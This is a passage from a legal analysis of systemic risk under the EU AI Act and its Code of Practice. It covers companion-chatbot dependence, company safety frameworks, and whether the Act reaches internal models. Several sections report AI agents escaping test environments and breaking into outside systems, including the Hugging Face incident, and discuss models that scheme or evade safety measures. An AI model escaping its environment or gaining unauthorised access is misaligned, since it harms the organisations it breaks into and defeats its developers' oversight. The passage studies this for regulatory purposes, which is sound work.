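If the 8 percent applied to all 3 million users, 240,000 would be seriously dependent. The developer must treat this as a systemic risk in the first row but may drop it in the second, although the same number of people suffer the same harm.

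The comparison between older and newer models is fair only if both run in the same app. If users become attached to a companion because the app stores last month's conversations, an older model with the same feature might be just as hard to leave, and the risk would not be specific to the new model's capabilities. If they become attached because of a lifelike voice that only the newest models can produce, that would suggest the risk is specific to those models' capabilities. Flattery is harder to classify. The Code counts propensities among the sources of systemic risk, but a developer could argue that a habit any small model can learn isn't specific to the most advanced ones.

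A developer could not reasonably drop the risk of emotional dependence just because people also became attached to older chatbots. That would apply the category reading, under which a kind of risk qualifies only if older models don't pose it at all. It would also be hard to justify dropping the risk without comparing the model to older ones. Under the Code's recitals, the precautionary principle applies to risks that lack good data, and signatories should take into account how fast people are adopting the models. A developer whose model already powers popular companions should therefore include emotional dependence until it has evidence that older models are just as bad.

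If it does, capability tiers would be a poor test of whether the risk is acceptable, because dependence also varies with users' loneliness and the app's design. The developer could instead require that fewer than 1 percent of regular users show serious dependence in an independent survey.

The developer would have to assess the risk that companies use such companions to steer how millions of lonely people vote, because every signatory must assess harmful manipulation. Even a signatory that properly drops emotional dependence as a risk must, under the Code, report individual cases of serious harm to a person's mental health. It must report them to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

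### What changed after the third draft

The March 2025 draft listed the same four risks as compulsory, under the name "selected types of systemic risk". The drafters had considered other risks but decided that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, dealt with them better. They named the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the draft, objected to three of the four risks. Hugging Face considered only cyber offence concrete enough to measure and mitigate, and suggested at least moving the rest to the list of other risks for now. It argued that small developers of open models could not show that they had dealt properly with risks on which there was no scientific consensus. The drafters kept all four. Hugging Face had also described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a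 plausible hazard. That view became harder to defend 16 months later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform.

Two of the definitions changed considerably:

| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Had to be capable of causing large-scale safety or security threats, or other systemic risks | No mention of these consequences |
| Harmful manipulation | Had to change people's decisions and be likely to cause significant harm on a large scale | Includes changes in beliefs, has no separate harm condition, but must be strategic and target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

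The final text requires every signatory to compile and analyse a list of other possible systemic risks, whereas the draft required them to add one only if they could reasonably foresee it. The final text also adds public mental health and concentration of power as examples, and replaces the stability of the financial system with "economic security". Without these changes, the companion-app developer would have had less reason to consider emotional dependence.

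At the same time, the final text makes it easier to reject a risk after considering it. In line with Article 3(65), a systemic risk must now have an impact on the Union market and spread across the value chain. The draft's list of characteristics did not require either.

### A broader list from academic research

While the drafters were working on the Code, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how researchers describe these risks. The team searched three databases for works that combined terms for AI with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact". The search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts. The team then checked 112 documents closely and kept 86.

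From these they drew 13 categories of risk. The Code's four specified risks cover only some of them:

| Category in the taxonomy | Place in the Code |
|---|---|
| Control | Specified, as loss of control |
| Warfare, defined through CBRN weapons | Specified, as CBRN |
| Security | Partly specified, through cyber offence |
| Democracy; information | Partly specified, through harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination; economy; environment; fundamental rights; harms to non-humans; power | Types or examples for the signatory's own search |
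| Governance; irreversible change | Not named as risks, although irreversibility is a contributing characteristic |

The four specified risks therefore omit eight of the 13 categories, except where manipulation causes the harm. But this doesn't prove that the compulsory list is too short. Uuk and Gutierrez's team quoted the Act's definition but used "systemic risk" for large-scale risks to society in general. They didn't check whether each risk was specific to high-impact capabilities or judge how plausible it was. Many of the works had not been peer reviewed, and the team created the categories from a quick first reading.

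The taxonomy also lists 50 sources of risk, many of which a provider can't find by examining its own model. These include competition between countries, AI development outpacing regulation, and "algorithmic monoculture", in which a few models dominate. Financial researchers would call monoculture a common exposure. The Code's 37 sources include the number of users and interactions with other models, but not society's dependence on a small number of models.

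*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on four risk areas: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. Only CBRN appears in the same form among the Code's specified risks. The survey took all four areas from Recital 110, which also mentions cyberattacks and problems of control, so the recital doesn't determine which risks the Code specifies. Critics have asked why threats to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, are not on the compulsory list.

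### What companies' own frameworks cover

Many AI companies publish frameworks that explain which dangers they test for and how they respond. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks, compared versions from April to September 2025 with the Code:

| Framework | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Partly, through autonomous AI research | Under evaluation | Considered but left out |
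| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; others under study | Partly, through self-improvement; autonomy under study | Yes | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Exploratory | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, July 2025 | Biological and chemical | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Partly, through deception of users |

Only the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks addressed all four risks at least in part. Fewer frameworks addressed manipulation than any other risk. Anthropic left manipulation out because it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood".

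Coverage had improved by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for its new index. Meta had added provisions on loss of control, and the institute credited Anthropic with solid tests of its models' ability to do AI research on their own and to scheme against their developers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had no published framework, and the institute also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. A company may have an unpublished framework, because signatories have to give the complete version to the AI Office but don't have to publish it.

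The index is not a neutral audit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that four of the nine companies, including Mistral, didn't answer its survey. This matters more for the grades than for the index's account of which risks the frameworks cover, which anyone can check against the published documents.

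Naming a risk also doesn't prove that a company tests for it properly. In July 2025, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed described substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A year later, the institute's reviewers still found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models could carry out AI research.

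The frameworks offer much less evidence of how companies search for other risks. In the 2025 versions, Meta planned workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and Google DeepMind promised to keep looking for other areas of severe risk. Anthropic's framework didn't specify how the company would look for new kinds of risk before release.

These searches also use a higher threshold than the Code's "significant impact". OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta's required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. The "net new" condition resembles the Act's requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, but the Act doesn't require a catastrophe. A company that relied on either framework alone would probably never compare how dependent people become on its old and new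 chatbots.

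## Whether loss of control and catastrophic misuse fit the definition

The Code of Practice requires signatories to treat loss of control, weapons risks and cyber offence as systemic. Because the Code can't widen the Act, a provider that contests a fine could still argue that some of these dangers fall outside Article 3(65). Anyone who wants to include them has to establish three premises, which follow the elements of the definition:

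1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. It would have a significant impact on the Union market.
3. It can spread at scale across the value chain.

A risk that fails any of these is not systemic in the Act's sense, however many people it could kill.

### What Recital 110 says

The best evidence for including these dangers is *Recital 110*, which mentions all of them:

| Subject | What the recital mentions |
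|---|---|
| Misuse | "potential intentional misuse" |
| Control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Weapons | Lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyber capabilities | Help with finding, exploiting or using vulnerabilities |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves or train other models |

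According to the recital, as published by DATUREX, a data-protection firm in Dresden, systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". They depend on conditions of misuse, the model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

Recital 110 is most naturally read as giving these dangers as examples of systemic risks, because the sentence about them begins with "In particular" and comes straight after a description of systemic risks. But the wording is slightly more cautious than the table suggests. It says that international approaches have identified "the need to pay attention to" these dangers but doesn't directly call them systemic risks, so a provider's lawyer could argue that it records a concern without classifying it.

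None of these examples refers to the market or the value chain. The recital comes closest to the idea of spread in its last example, an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community. An epidemic would fit that description even if it had nothing to do with products built on a model.

### How much a recital can settle

The Court of Justice has limited what a preamble can do. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), it held that a recital may help interpret a rule but can't itself be a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it also ruled out using a preamble to interpret provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

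Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, applies these cases to the Act's exemption for scientific research. Recital 109 seems to exempt anyone who uses a model for scientific research, even if the developer built it for something else, but Article 2(6) exempts only models both developed and put into service solely for that purpose. Pistillo argues that the article prevails.

By the same logic, Recital 110 can help a court choose between possible meanings of "value chain" or "significant impact", but it can't remove either condition. A weapons risk that could never spread across the value chain would fall outside the definition, even though the recital mentions weapons.

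Still, if a court read Article 3(65) so narrowly that no weapons or control risk could ever qualify as systemic, much of Recital 110 would be pointless. A court would probably avoid that result if the article's wording allowed another reading. The recital therefore makes it very likely that these kinds of risk can be systemic, but it doesn't prove that every example of them is.

### Do the dangers come from high-impact capabilities?

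Recital 110 includes lowered barriers to misuse among the risks it lists. This fits the level reading, which compares leading models with older ones, because a model lowers a barrier only if it lets someone do what they couldn't do before.

The case for including cyberattacks is strong. An open letter summarised by Uuk argues that the newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities in 2026. The letter comes from groups that campaign for stricter enforcement, but break-ins by several companies' models that year support its claim.

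Loss of control is harder to assess, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In October, independent experts on the Commission's Scientific Panel warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In OpenAI's own test, however, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised targets far more reliably than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol.

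As with the login pages, a newer model can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often. Suppose a developer gives two models 1,000 tasks each. The older model tries to leave its test environment 50 times and succeeds once. The newer one tries only 10 times but succeeds five times. The increase in escapes comes from the newer model's greater capabilities, so loss of control can satisfy the first premise.

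### Would they affect the Union market?

Catastrophic misuse easily satisfies this premise. An epidemic or a large cyberattack would close businesses and interrupt trade, which is an impact on the market even on the economic reading.

The low probability of a catastrophe doesn't change this, because the impact that counts is the one the harm would have if it happened.

Whether loss of control fits the definition depends on what the model does afterwards. A model that copies itself to a server in Arizona and then sits idle has no effect on the EU market, but one that goes on to disrupt card payments in Frankfurt affects it directly. The Code's definition of loss of control doesn't mention these effects, so a provider also has to explain how losing control could lead to damage in the EU.

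### Three test cases

The third premise causes the most trouble, though not in every case.

| Case | Element under most strain |
|---|---|
| A released model helps one group carry out a single biological attack | Spread across the value chain |
| Thousands of customers misuse a cyber-capable model | Specificity to high-impact capabilities |
| A model escapes its developer's control before release | Spread across the value chain, because there may be no product |

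#### One biological attack

In a hypothetical case, a group uses a leading model, through an ordinary chatbot, to help it attack a European city with a biological weapon. The attack would have failed with only an older model's help. Hundreds of people die and the city shuts down for weeks.

The risk is specific to the model's capabilities, and its impact on the market is large. But one group used one product, and any infection would spread between people rather than through products built on the model.

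One answer is that the *risk* had already spread before the attack. If 400 products use the model and all offer the same dangerous help, the group could have used any of them. This answer fits the French wording of Article 3(65), which requires the risk to spread, but it fits the German wording less well, because that suggests the impact must spread.

The weakness of this answer is that almost any fault in a widely licensed model would meet the condition. The condition would still exclude some cases, such as a model supplied only to three laboratories that couldn't pass it on, because the dangerous help would not be available at scale.

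The other answer stretches the term "value chain" too far by including the victims because the model's output affected them. If bank robbers escape in a stolen van, the bank doesn't become part of the van maker's value chain.

The first answer is better, and Recital 110 supports it by mentioning weapons. The risk of biological misuse of a widely available model therefore probably qualifies as systemic, even though a single attack doesn't spread through products.

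#### Thousands of customers

A developer sells a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Security firms build it into their products, and 3,000 of their customers use those products to attack businesses across the EU.

The value chain is easy to see here because the model reaches the attackers through the security firms' products. The damage then reaches thousands of businesses. Both the risk and the impact spread, so differences between the language versions matter much less.

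The provider's best argument is that the risk is not specific to the model's capabilities. Suppose attackers could have done the same damage with last year's model, and the total harm is higher only because the new model has ten times as many users. The increase would then come from the model's reach rather than its capabilities, so the risk would not satisfy the first premise, even though the harm is enormous.

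A controlled test could show whether the capabilities increase the danger. If 3 out of 100 amateurs complete a simulated attack with the old model and 30 out of 100 do with the new one, the new model is much more dangerous to the public, even if both models have the same number of users.

The provider could also object that its customers, not its model, caused the damage. This argument is weak because Article 3(65) doesn't require the model to be the only cause, and Recital 110 expressly includes conditions of misuse.

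#### An escape before release

If an unreleased model escaped its developer's control during testing and disrupted computers at several European companies, the damage might be serious enough to affect the market. But no customer would have the model, and no product would contain it.

The definition requires only that the risk *can* spread. If the developer plans to release the model next month, the same behaviour could appear in every product built on it, so the escape is a warning of a systemic risk even though the damage so far hasn't passed through a value chain.

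If the developer never plans to release the model, the third premise probably fails unless the model is connected to products in some other way. For example, the company might use it to write training data for models that it does sell, and faults could pass into those models. Recital 110 supports counting this as a connection, because it mentions risks from models that train other models.

### Does the Act apply before release?

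Even if an escape fits Article 3(65), the developer may not have owed any duties at the time. Pistillo distinguishes a model on its way to the market from one that a company uses only internally. Internal models matter because they are often the most capable. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 six months before the public did. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

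#### The case against

Three provisions limit the Act's reach before release:

- Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.
- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

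Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, argues that the Act's definitions leave a gap. A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the market, so a model kept inside the company may not trigger a provider's duties.

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The AI Act contains no such express requirement. This suggests that EU legislators didn't think about internal use in the same way, though it doesn't prove that they meant to exclude it.

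#### Models on their way to the market

The best textual argument for earlier duties is in Article 55(1)(b). It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of their models, as well as from their release or use.

The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the obligations apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, and cover potential loss of control. The law firm Arnold & Porter described the same view of the lifecycle in *Generally Speaking* (2025).

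The word "development" doesn't by itself establish whether the duty begins before release. A provider might have to assess after release whether someone tampered with the training data, which would also be a risk from development. So the word would have a purpose even if the duty began only at release.

But if a model is heading for the market, assessing it only at release would be too late to prevent an escape during training. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the related point that a model may pose systemic risks during training, as it develops abilities that could help it deceive people or evade safety measures. The Act also requires some providers to notify the Commission before training is complete, so not all of its rules for general-purpose models start at release.

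The Commission's view is therefore reasonable for these models, but Article 2(8) is still a serious obstacle to it. A court could limit that article's exclusion to ordinary research activity and still require an assessment of the risks the activity creates, though the text doesn't expressly draw that distinction.

#### Models that stay inside the company

For internal models, Pistillo's main argument has three steps:

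1. A company usually gives an internal model tools and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. Supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service under Article 3(11).
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that puts its own model into service as part of its own system should be treated as having placed the model on the market.

The duties for general-purpose models would then apply even though no customer could buy or use the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that internal models are outside the Act.

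The second step depends on where people use the system. It holds if employees in Dublin use the model, but probably not if only engineers in San Francisco do. This is odd, since a model that escapes in San Francisco could do just as much damage in Europe.

The third step relies on a recital that also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

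The Commission's guidelines make a similar distinction. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for serving third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that only plans staff holidays probably wouldn't count. A model that produces training data for the company's next commercial model might, although the company could argue that it had other ways to make the data.

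A company might instead rely on the exclusion for scientific research, but Pistillo considers it narrow. Recital 25 separately mentions product-oriented research, which has to comply once the resulting system is put into service.

Pistillo draws the line between the two by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific, while using a leading model to speed up the development of the next product would not. The comparison has limits, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, are enormous.

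Pistillo also points out that excluding internal general-purpose models could have the strange effect that the Act covers a company's internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on its most powerful ones. That is a good reason for legislators to clarify the law, but it can't replace the missing words in Article 2. Whether the Act covers internal models remains open and will probably depend on how closely each model is connected to products or people in the EU.

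### The Hugging Face break-in as a legal test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents entered the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The incident raises almost every difficulty in the escape case.

The agents ran on more than one model. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Andrš, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was also involved. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the Act didn't cover it, although it could still argue that Article 2(8) exempted the testing. To apply the Act to the research model, the Commission would need one of the more contested arguments about internal use.

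#### Can an escape bring the Act into play?

According to Bot Mutiny, a Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

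Scannell is right that the official's theory is weak. *Affecting* the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but *placing a model on* that market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. An agent that breaks into another company's computers affects the market without its developer having placed the model on it.

The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on what OpenAI did before the escape. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the poor assessment would be the breach, even if nothing had escaped. But the Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to at least one of the models.

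Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, notes in Soares' article that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control involuntarily. He asks whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the loss of control. Examining the precautions seems fairer, since almost no developer wants its model to escape.

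#### Does the incident fit Article 3(65)?

The incident plausibly satisfies the first premise, because the agents needed advanced cyber skills and the ability to work on their own. The second premise is less certain. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU, but that doesn't prove a *significant* impact on the market. The Commission could rely on foreseeable damage instead, since many businesses get models from the platform.

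The third premise is the weakest because the agents went from OpenAI's evaluation to Hugging Face without passing through any product built on OpenAI's models. The Commission would have to show that the same behaviour could appear in customers' products. It could show this more easily for Sol than for a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

The Commission can enforce some duties without showing that loss of control and catastrophic misuse fit the definition. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An incident can be reportable even if it hasn't spread across the value chain.

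*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that a report is missing for an earlier incident, in May, when OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

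### The Commission's questions

The Commission is also examining Anthropic. During tests, one of the company's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in its first requests to leading providers, the Office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

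In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk's summary lists four subjects, each of which bears on a legal point in this dispute:

| Subject of the question | Why it matters legally |
|---|---|
| How many incidents there were | Whether the company reported what it had to |
| Where the EU was affected | Impact on the Union market |
| How the company changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices | The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk |
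| Reports that new models are technically harder to monitor | Whether the risk of losing control grows with capabilities |

None of these questions directly concerns the value chain, which is the hardest element to prove for an escape. The Commission may be collecting facts before choosing a legal theory, or it may think the risk assessment and reporting duties are enough.

The available penalties also fit released models better than internal ones. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. The Commission can't withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down one model and switched to another. He suggested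 that regulators specify safety measures in advance, such as limits on internet access until a company has solved the problem.

According to Stanciuc's article of 6 December 2026, the Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them in December or delay them until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a finding that either company broke the Act.

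## The objection that the concept is too vague

A provider facing a fine for neglecting a systemic risk can argue, with some justification, that it could not have known the risk counted as systemic. For example, whether a biological attack meets the last condition of Article 3(65) depends partly on whether the provider reads the French or the German text.

Some critics argue that the term is so vague that providers can't foresee their duties. Others object that the law leaves political choices to companies and the Commission, or that experts from different fields can't assess such a broad kind of risk in compatible ways. A clearer definition would make the duties easier to foresee, but the experts could still disagree about how to measure the risk.

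### What legal certainty requires

Legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people and companies to foresee how they will be affected. The EU courts apply it more strictly to rules that can cost someone money. But A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary on a Digital Services Act ruling, points out that a rule can comply even if its meaning is open to some doubt. The Court of Justice has accepted open terms in media and platform law, for instance where legislators wanted a rule to keep pace with changing circumstances or wanted companies to choose how to reach a goal.

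A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour and a duty to drive with reasonable care can both be lawful. Reasonable care can't be calculated exactly, but drivers know that it rules out reading a newspaper at the wheel. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also has fairly clear cases, such as a widely sold model that gives amateurs far more help with nerve agents than any older model. A companion chatbot that makes 1.2 percent of its users seriously dependent, compared with 1 percent for its predecessor, is a doubtful case. The Act doesn't have to settle every such case in advance, but the objection gets stronger the more of them there are.

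### Can providers foresee their duties?

Carey argues that the AI Act creates more uncertainty than it resolves. Nobody knows exactly what harm the most advanced models will cause, and Carey sees "systemic risk" as mainly a stand-in for that ignorance. On this view, legislators made a temporary lack of knowledge a lasting feature of the rules when they wrote the term into law, which Carey calls the institutionalisation of uncertainty.

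Part of the problem is that the tests compare a new model with existing ones. Developers planning next year's model can find out how it compares with this year's, but not which dangers they are supposed to prevent under the law. Carey adds that any judgement of a model's capabilities before release is only an approximation.

Annex XIII also doesn't weight its criteria. Suppose one model has 30,000 business users but mediocre test results, while another has only 200 users but is better than any rival at working autonomously. The annex gives no way to tell which is closer to designation. Carey finds it unclear whether the Commission must consider every criterion or can choose among them. The overall assessment called for in Recital 111 only partly resolves this.

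#### Luhmann's empty formulas

Carey explains why this matters by citing the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that the main function of law is to stabilise expectations. A tenant whose landlord must give three months' notice can plan around that rule, even though some landlords break it. Planning is harder if the rule changes whenever the facts do. For example, a provider knows how the Commission can change the compute threshold, but not what the next threshold will be.

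Luhmann also criticised legal wording that leaves every decision open and only gives the impression that something is happening, comparing it to an empty formula. Carey applies this criticism to the compute threshold, because no one can tell from the number 10²⁵ what a systemic risk is or which risks a provider should prevent.

The criticism doesn't apply well to the threshold, because its precise number determines which providers face the presumption. In a passage that Carey quotes in a footnote, Luhmann accepted that "technically informed arbitrariness" is "not the worst" solution when the law has to resort to such formulas, although he didn't consider it a specifically legal one. The threshold is a good example of such arbitrariness. "Society as a whole" is much closer to an empty formula, since it sounds like a limit but excludes almost nothing.

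Carey also objects that the threshold implies smaller models pose no systemic risk. But under the Act, a smaller model can still be classified as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or by designation. The objection that risk doesn't rise in proportion to compute is stronger, since training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses to answer questions.

#### A total, not a speed

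Carey describes the threshold as a number of operations per second, but the Act counts the total number of operations used in training. A group of chips that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second reaches 10²⁵ after about 116 days, and a group half as fast reaches it after about 231 days, so models trained on either can reach the threshold. If 10²⁵ were a speed, no existing computer would come close to it, and the presumption would never apply. Carey also gives a figure of one million registered end-users for designation, but Annex XIII contains no such number.

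These slips don't affect the argument that the tests look backwards. But the difference between a speed and a total matters for legal certainty, because a company can calculate the total from its training plan before training starts. Carey also expected the Commission to adjust the threshold often, yet it was still 10²⁵ in December 2026. So far, providers have had a threshold that may be out of date rather than one that is unpredictable.

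#### Which providers, and which risks?

The usual defence of the Act is that the compute threshold shows which providers have the extra duties, while the Code of Practice explains what those duties involve. This works for some questions but not for others:

| A provider's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the presumption apply to a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations? | Yes |
| Does a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations have high-impact capabilities if it scores just below the leaders? | Unclear, because the Act sets no cut-off |
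| Must the provider assess whether its leading model helps people make nerve agents? | Yes if it signed the Code, and very probably if it didn't, since Recital 110 mentions chemical weapons |
| Must it treat emotional dependence as a systemic risk? | Only if the danger is specific to the newest capabilities, but no provision sets the size of the increase |

The threshold can't be used to answer the last two questions. The Code helps more, because it names four risks and sets out a procedure for finding others. That procedure can be applied to emotional dependence, but the Code doesn't settle whether it counts as a systemic risk.

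A better defence would treat Article 55 mainly as a duty to assess risks carefully. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks, so a provider could comply by searching seriously for risks, comparing its model with older ones and recording its reasons, even if the Commission would have decided a doubtful case differently. The fine against Temu under the Digital Services Act fits this approach, because the Commission objected to the quality of Temu's evidence. Providers can foresee what a duty to use good evidence requires much more easily than they can foresee the right answer to every question. However, Article 55 doesn't expressly protect a provider that assesses a risk carefully but reaches the wrong conclusion.

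Some uncertainty is also unavoidable when regulating dangers that nobody has seen yet. Carey cites the legal scholar Julia Black on the trade-off between detailed rules, which make it hard for regulators to adapt, and loose rules, which make it hard for companies to plan. ChatGPT fitted poorly into the detailed categories of the original AI Act proposal. Carey doesn't conclude that general-purpose models should go unregulated.

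The objection is strongest where legislators could have been clearer without making the law less able to deal with new dangers. For example, they could have defined "value chain" or specified which older model a provider should use for comparison.

### Who makes the political choices?

Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, argues that managing systemic risks under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act involves political choices, which EU law reserves for the EU's legislators. This objection would remain even if every provider knew exactly what the Commission wanted.

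The argument starts from *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment about private bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme and calculated how much steel companies had to pay into it. The Court of Justice held that an EU institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion to make policy. In *Short Selling* (2014), the Court applied similar limits to an EU agency that could ban certain trades in an emergency. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), legislators can let the Commission change only the "non-essential" parts of a law.

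Palumbo draws on these and later cases to list choices that belong to the legislature, including balancing interests in a controversial matter and setting the basis for serious interference with fundamental rights. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea, for example, the Court held that legislators had to decide what powers border guards would have over the people they intercepted.

Managing systemic risks seems to involve the same kinds of choices. A company has to decide what "public security" or "society as a whole" means, how much danger to accept, and when protecting the public justifies restricting someone's rights. The Commission then decides whether the company's answers are good enough. Palumbo concludes that this arrangement risks breaching the EU treaties and that the lack of objective criteria makes arbitrary decisions more likely.

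#### Platforms and AI models compared

The objection is strongest for platforms. Suppose a social network hides legal posts that exaggerate a vaccine's side effects because it considers them a risk to public health. The company has then restricted its users' speech based on a trade-off that no legislator made for that kind of post.

Palumbo's argument is much weaker for weapons risks and cyberattacks. An AI developer that stops its model from explaining how to make a virus more contagious doesn't remove anything another person has published. Some biologists may lose useful help with their research, but few people would call it politically controversial to keep such instructions from terrorists. The developer can also measure how much the model helps with such tasks, so a court has something objective to review.

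The objection regains much of its force when the risk is harmful manipulation. Suppose a developer stops its model from writing personalised election messages. A large party can hire people to write them, but a small one may have relied on the model, so the decision affects political competition. The developer might instead allow the messages and require a label, or block only false ones. Choosing among these options requires a view of what makes a campaign fair, which the Act doesn't supply.

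There are two good replies to the objection as a whole. One is that the bodies in *Meroni* exercised power over other companies, whereas an AI provider mostly makes decisions about its own product. The other is that many laws require companies to judge whether their products are safe, and people don't usually regard this as making policy. This reply is weaker when a product is so widely used that its restrictions affect what millions of people can read or write.

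The other reply comes from *Short Selling*, in which the Court upheld the agency's powers because the law limited them with conditions and criteria. Article 3(65) of the AI Act also sets conditions, which the Digital Services Act does not. However obscure these conditions are, they leave providers and the Commission less freedom to decide what counts as systemic risk.

The Court of Justice hasn't decided whether the *Meroni* limits apply to companies that assess their own risks. A court that shared Palumbo's concern could also interpret Article 55's vaguest terms narrowly instead of striking the article down.

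### Experts who measure the same risk differently

Even a provider that knows which risks to assess may get incompatible answers from the experts it consults in different disciplines. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario raise this problem in *Regulating the Undefined* (2025), a paper on the Digital Services Act with an appendix on the AI Act.

Suppose a developer asks three experts whether its new model poses a greater cyber risk than the old one. They agree that criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to break into European companies and hospitals, and that each successful attempt costs €10 million.

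- A security engineer tests both models on software with known flaws. Two of the 100 attacks succeed with the old model and six with the new one, so the expected loss triples from €20 million to €60 million.
- An economist points out that companies will also use the new model for defence, which the old one was too weak to help with. If they repair 80 percent of the flaws first, only 1.2 attacks succeed on average. The expected loss falls to €12 million.
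- A health researcher counts patients instead of euros. Hospitals repair their software more slowly than other organisations, so the number of patients who miss urgent treatment rises from 50 to 120.

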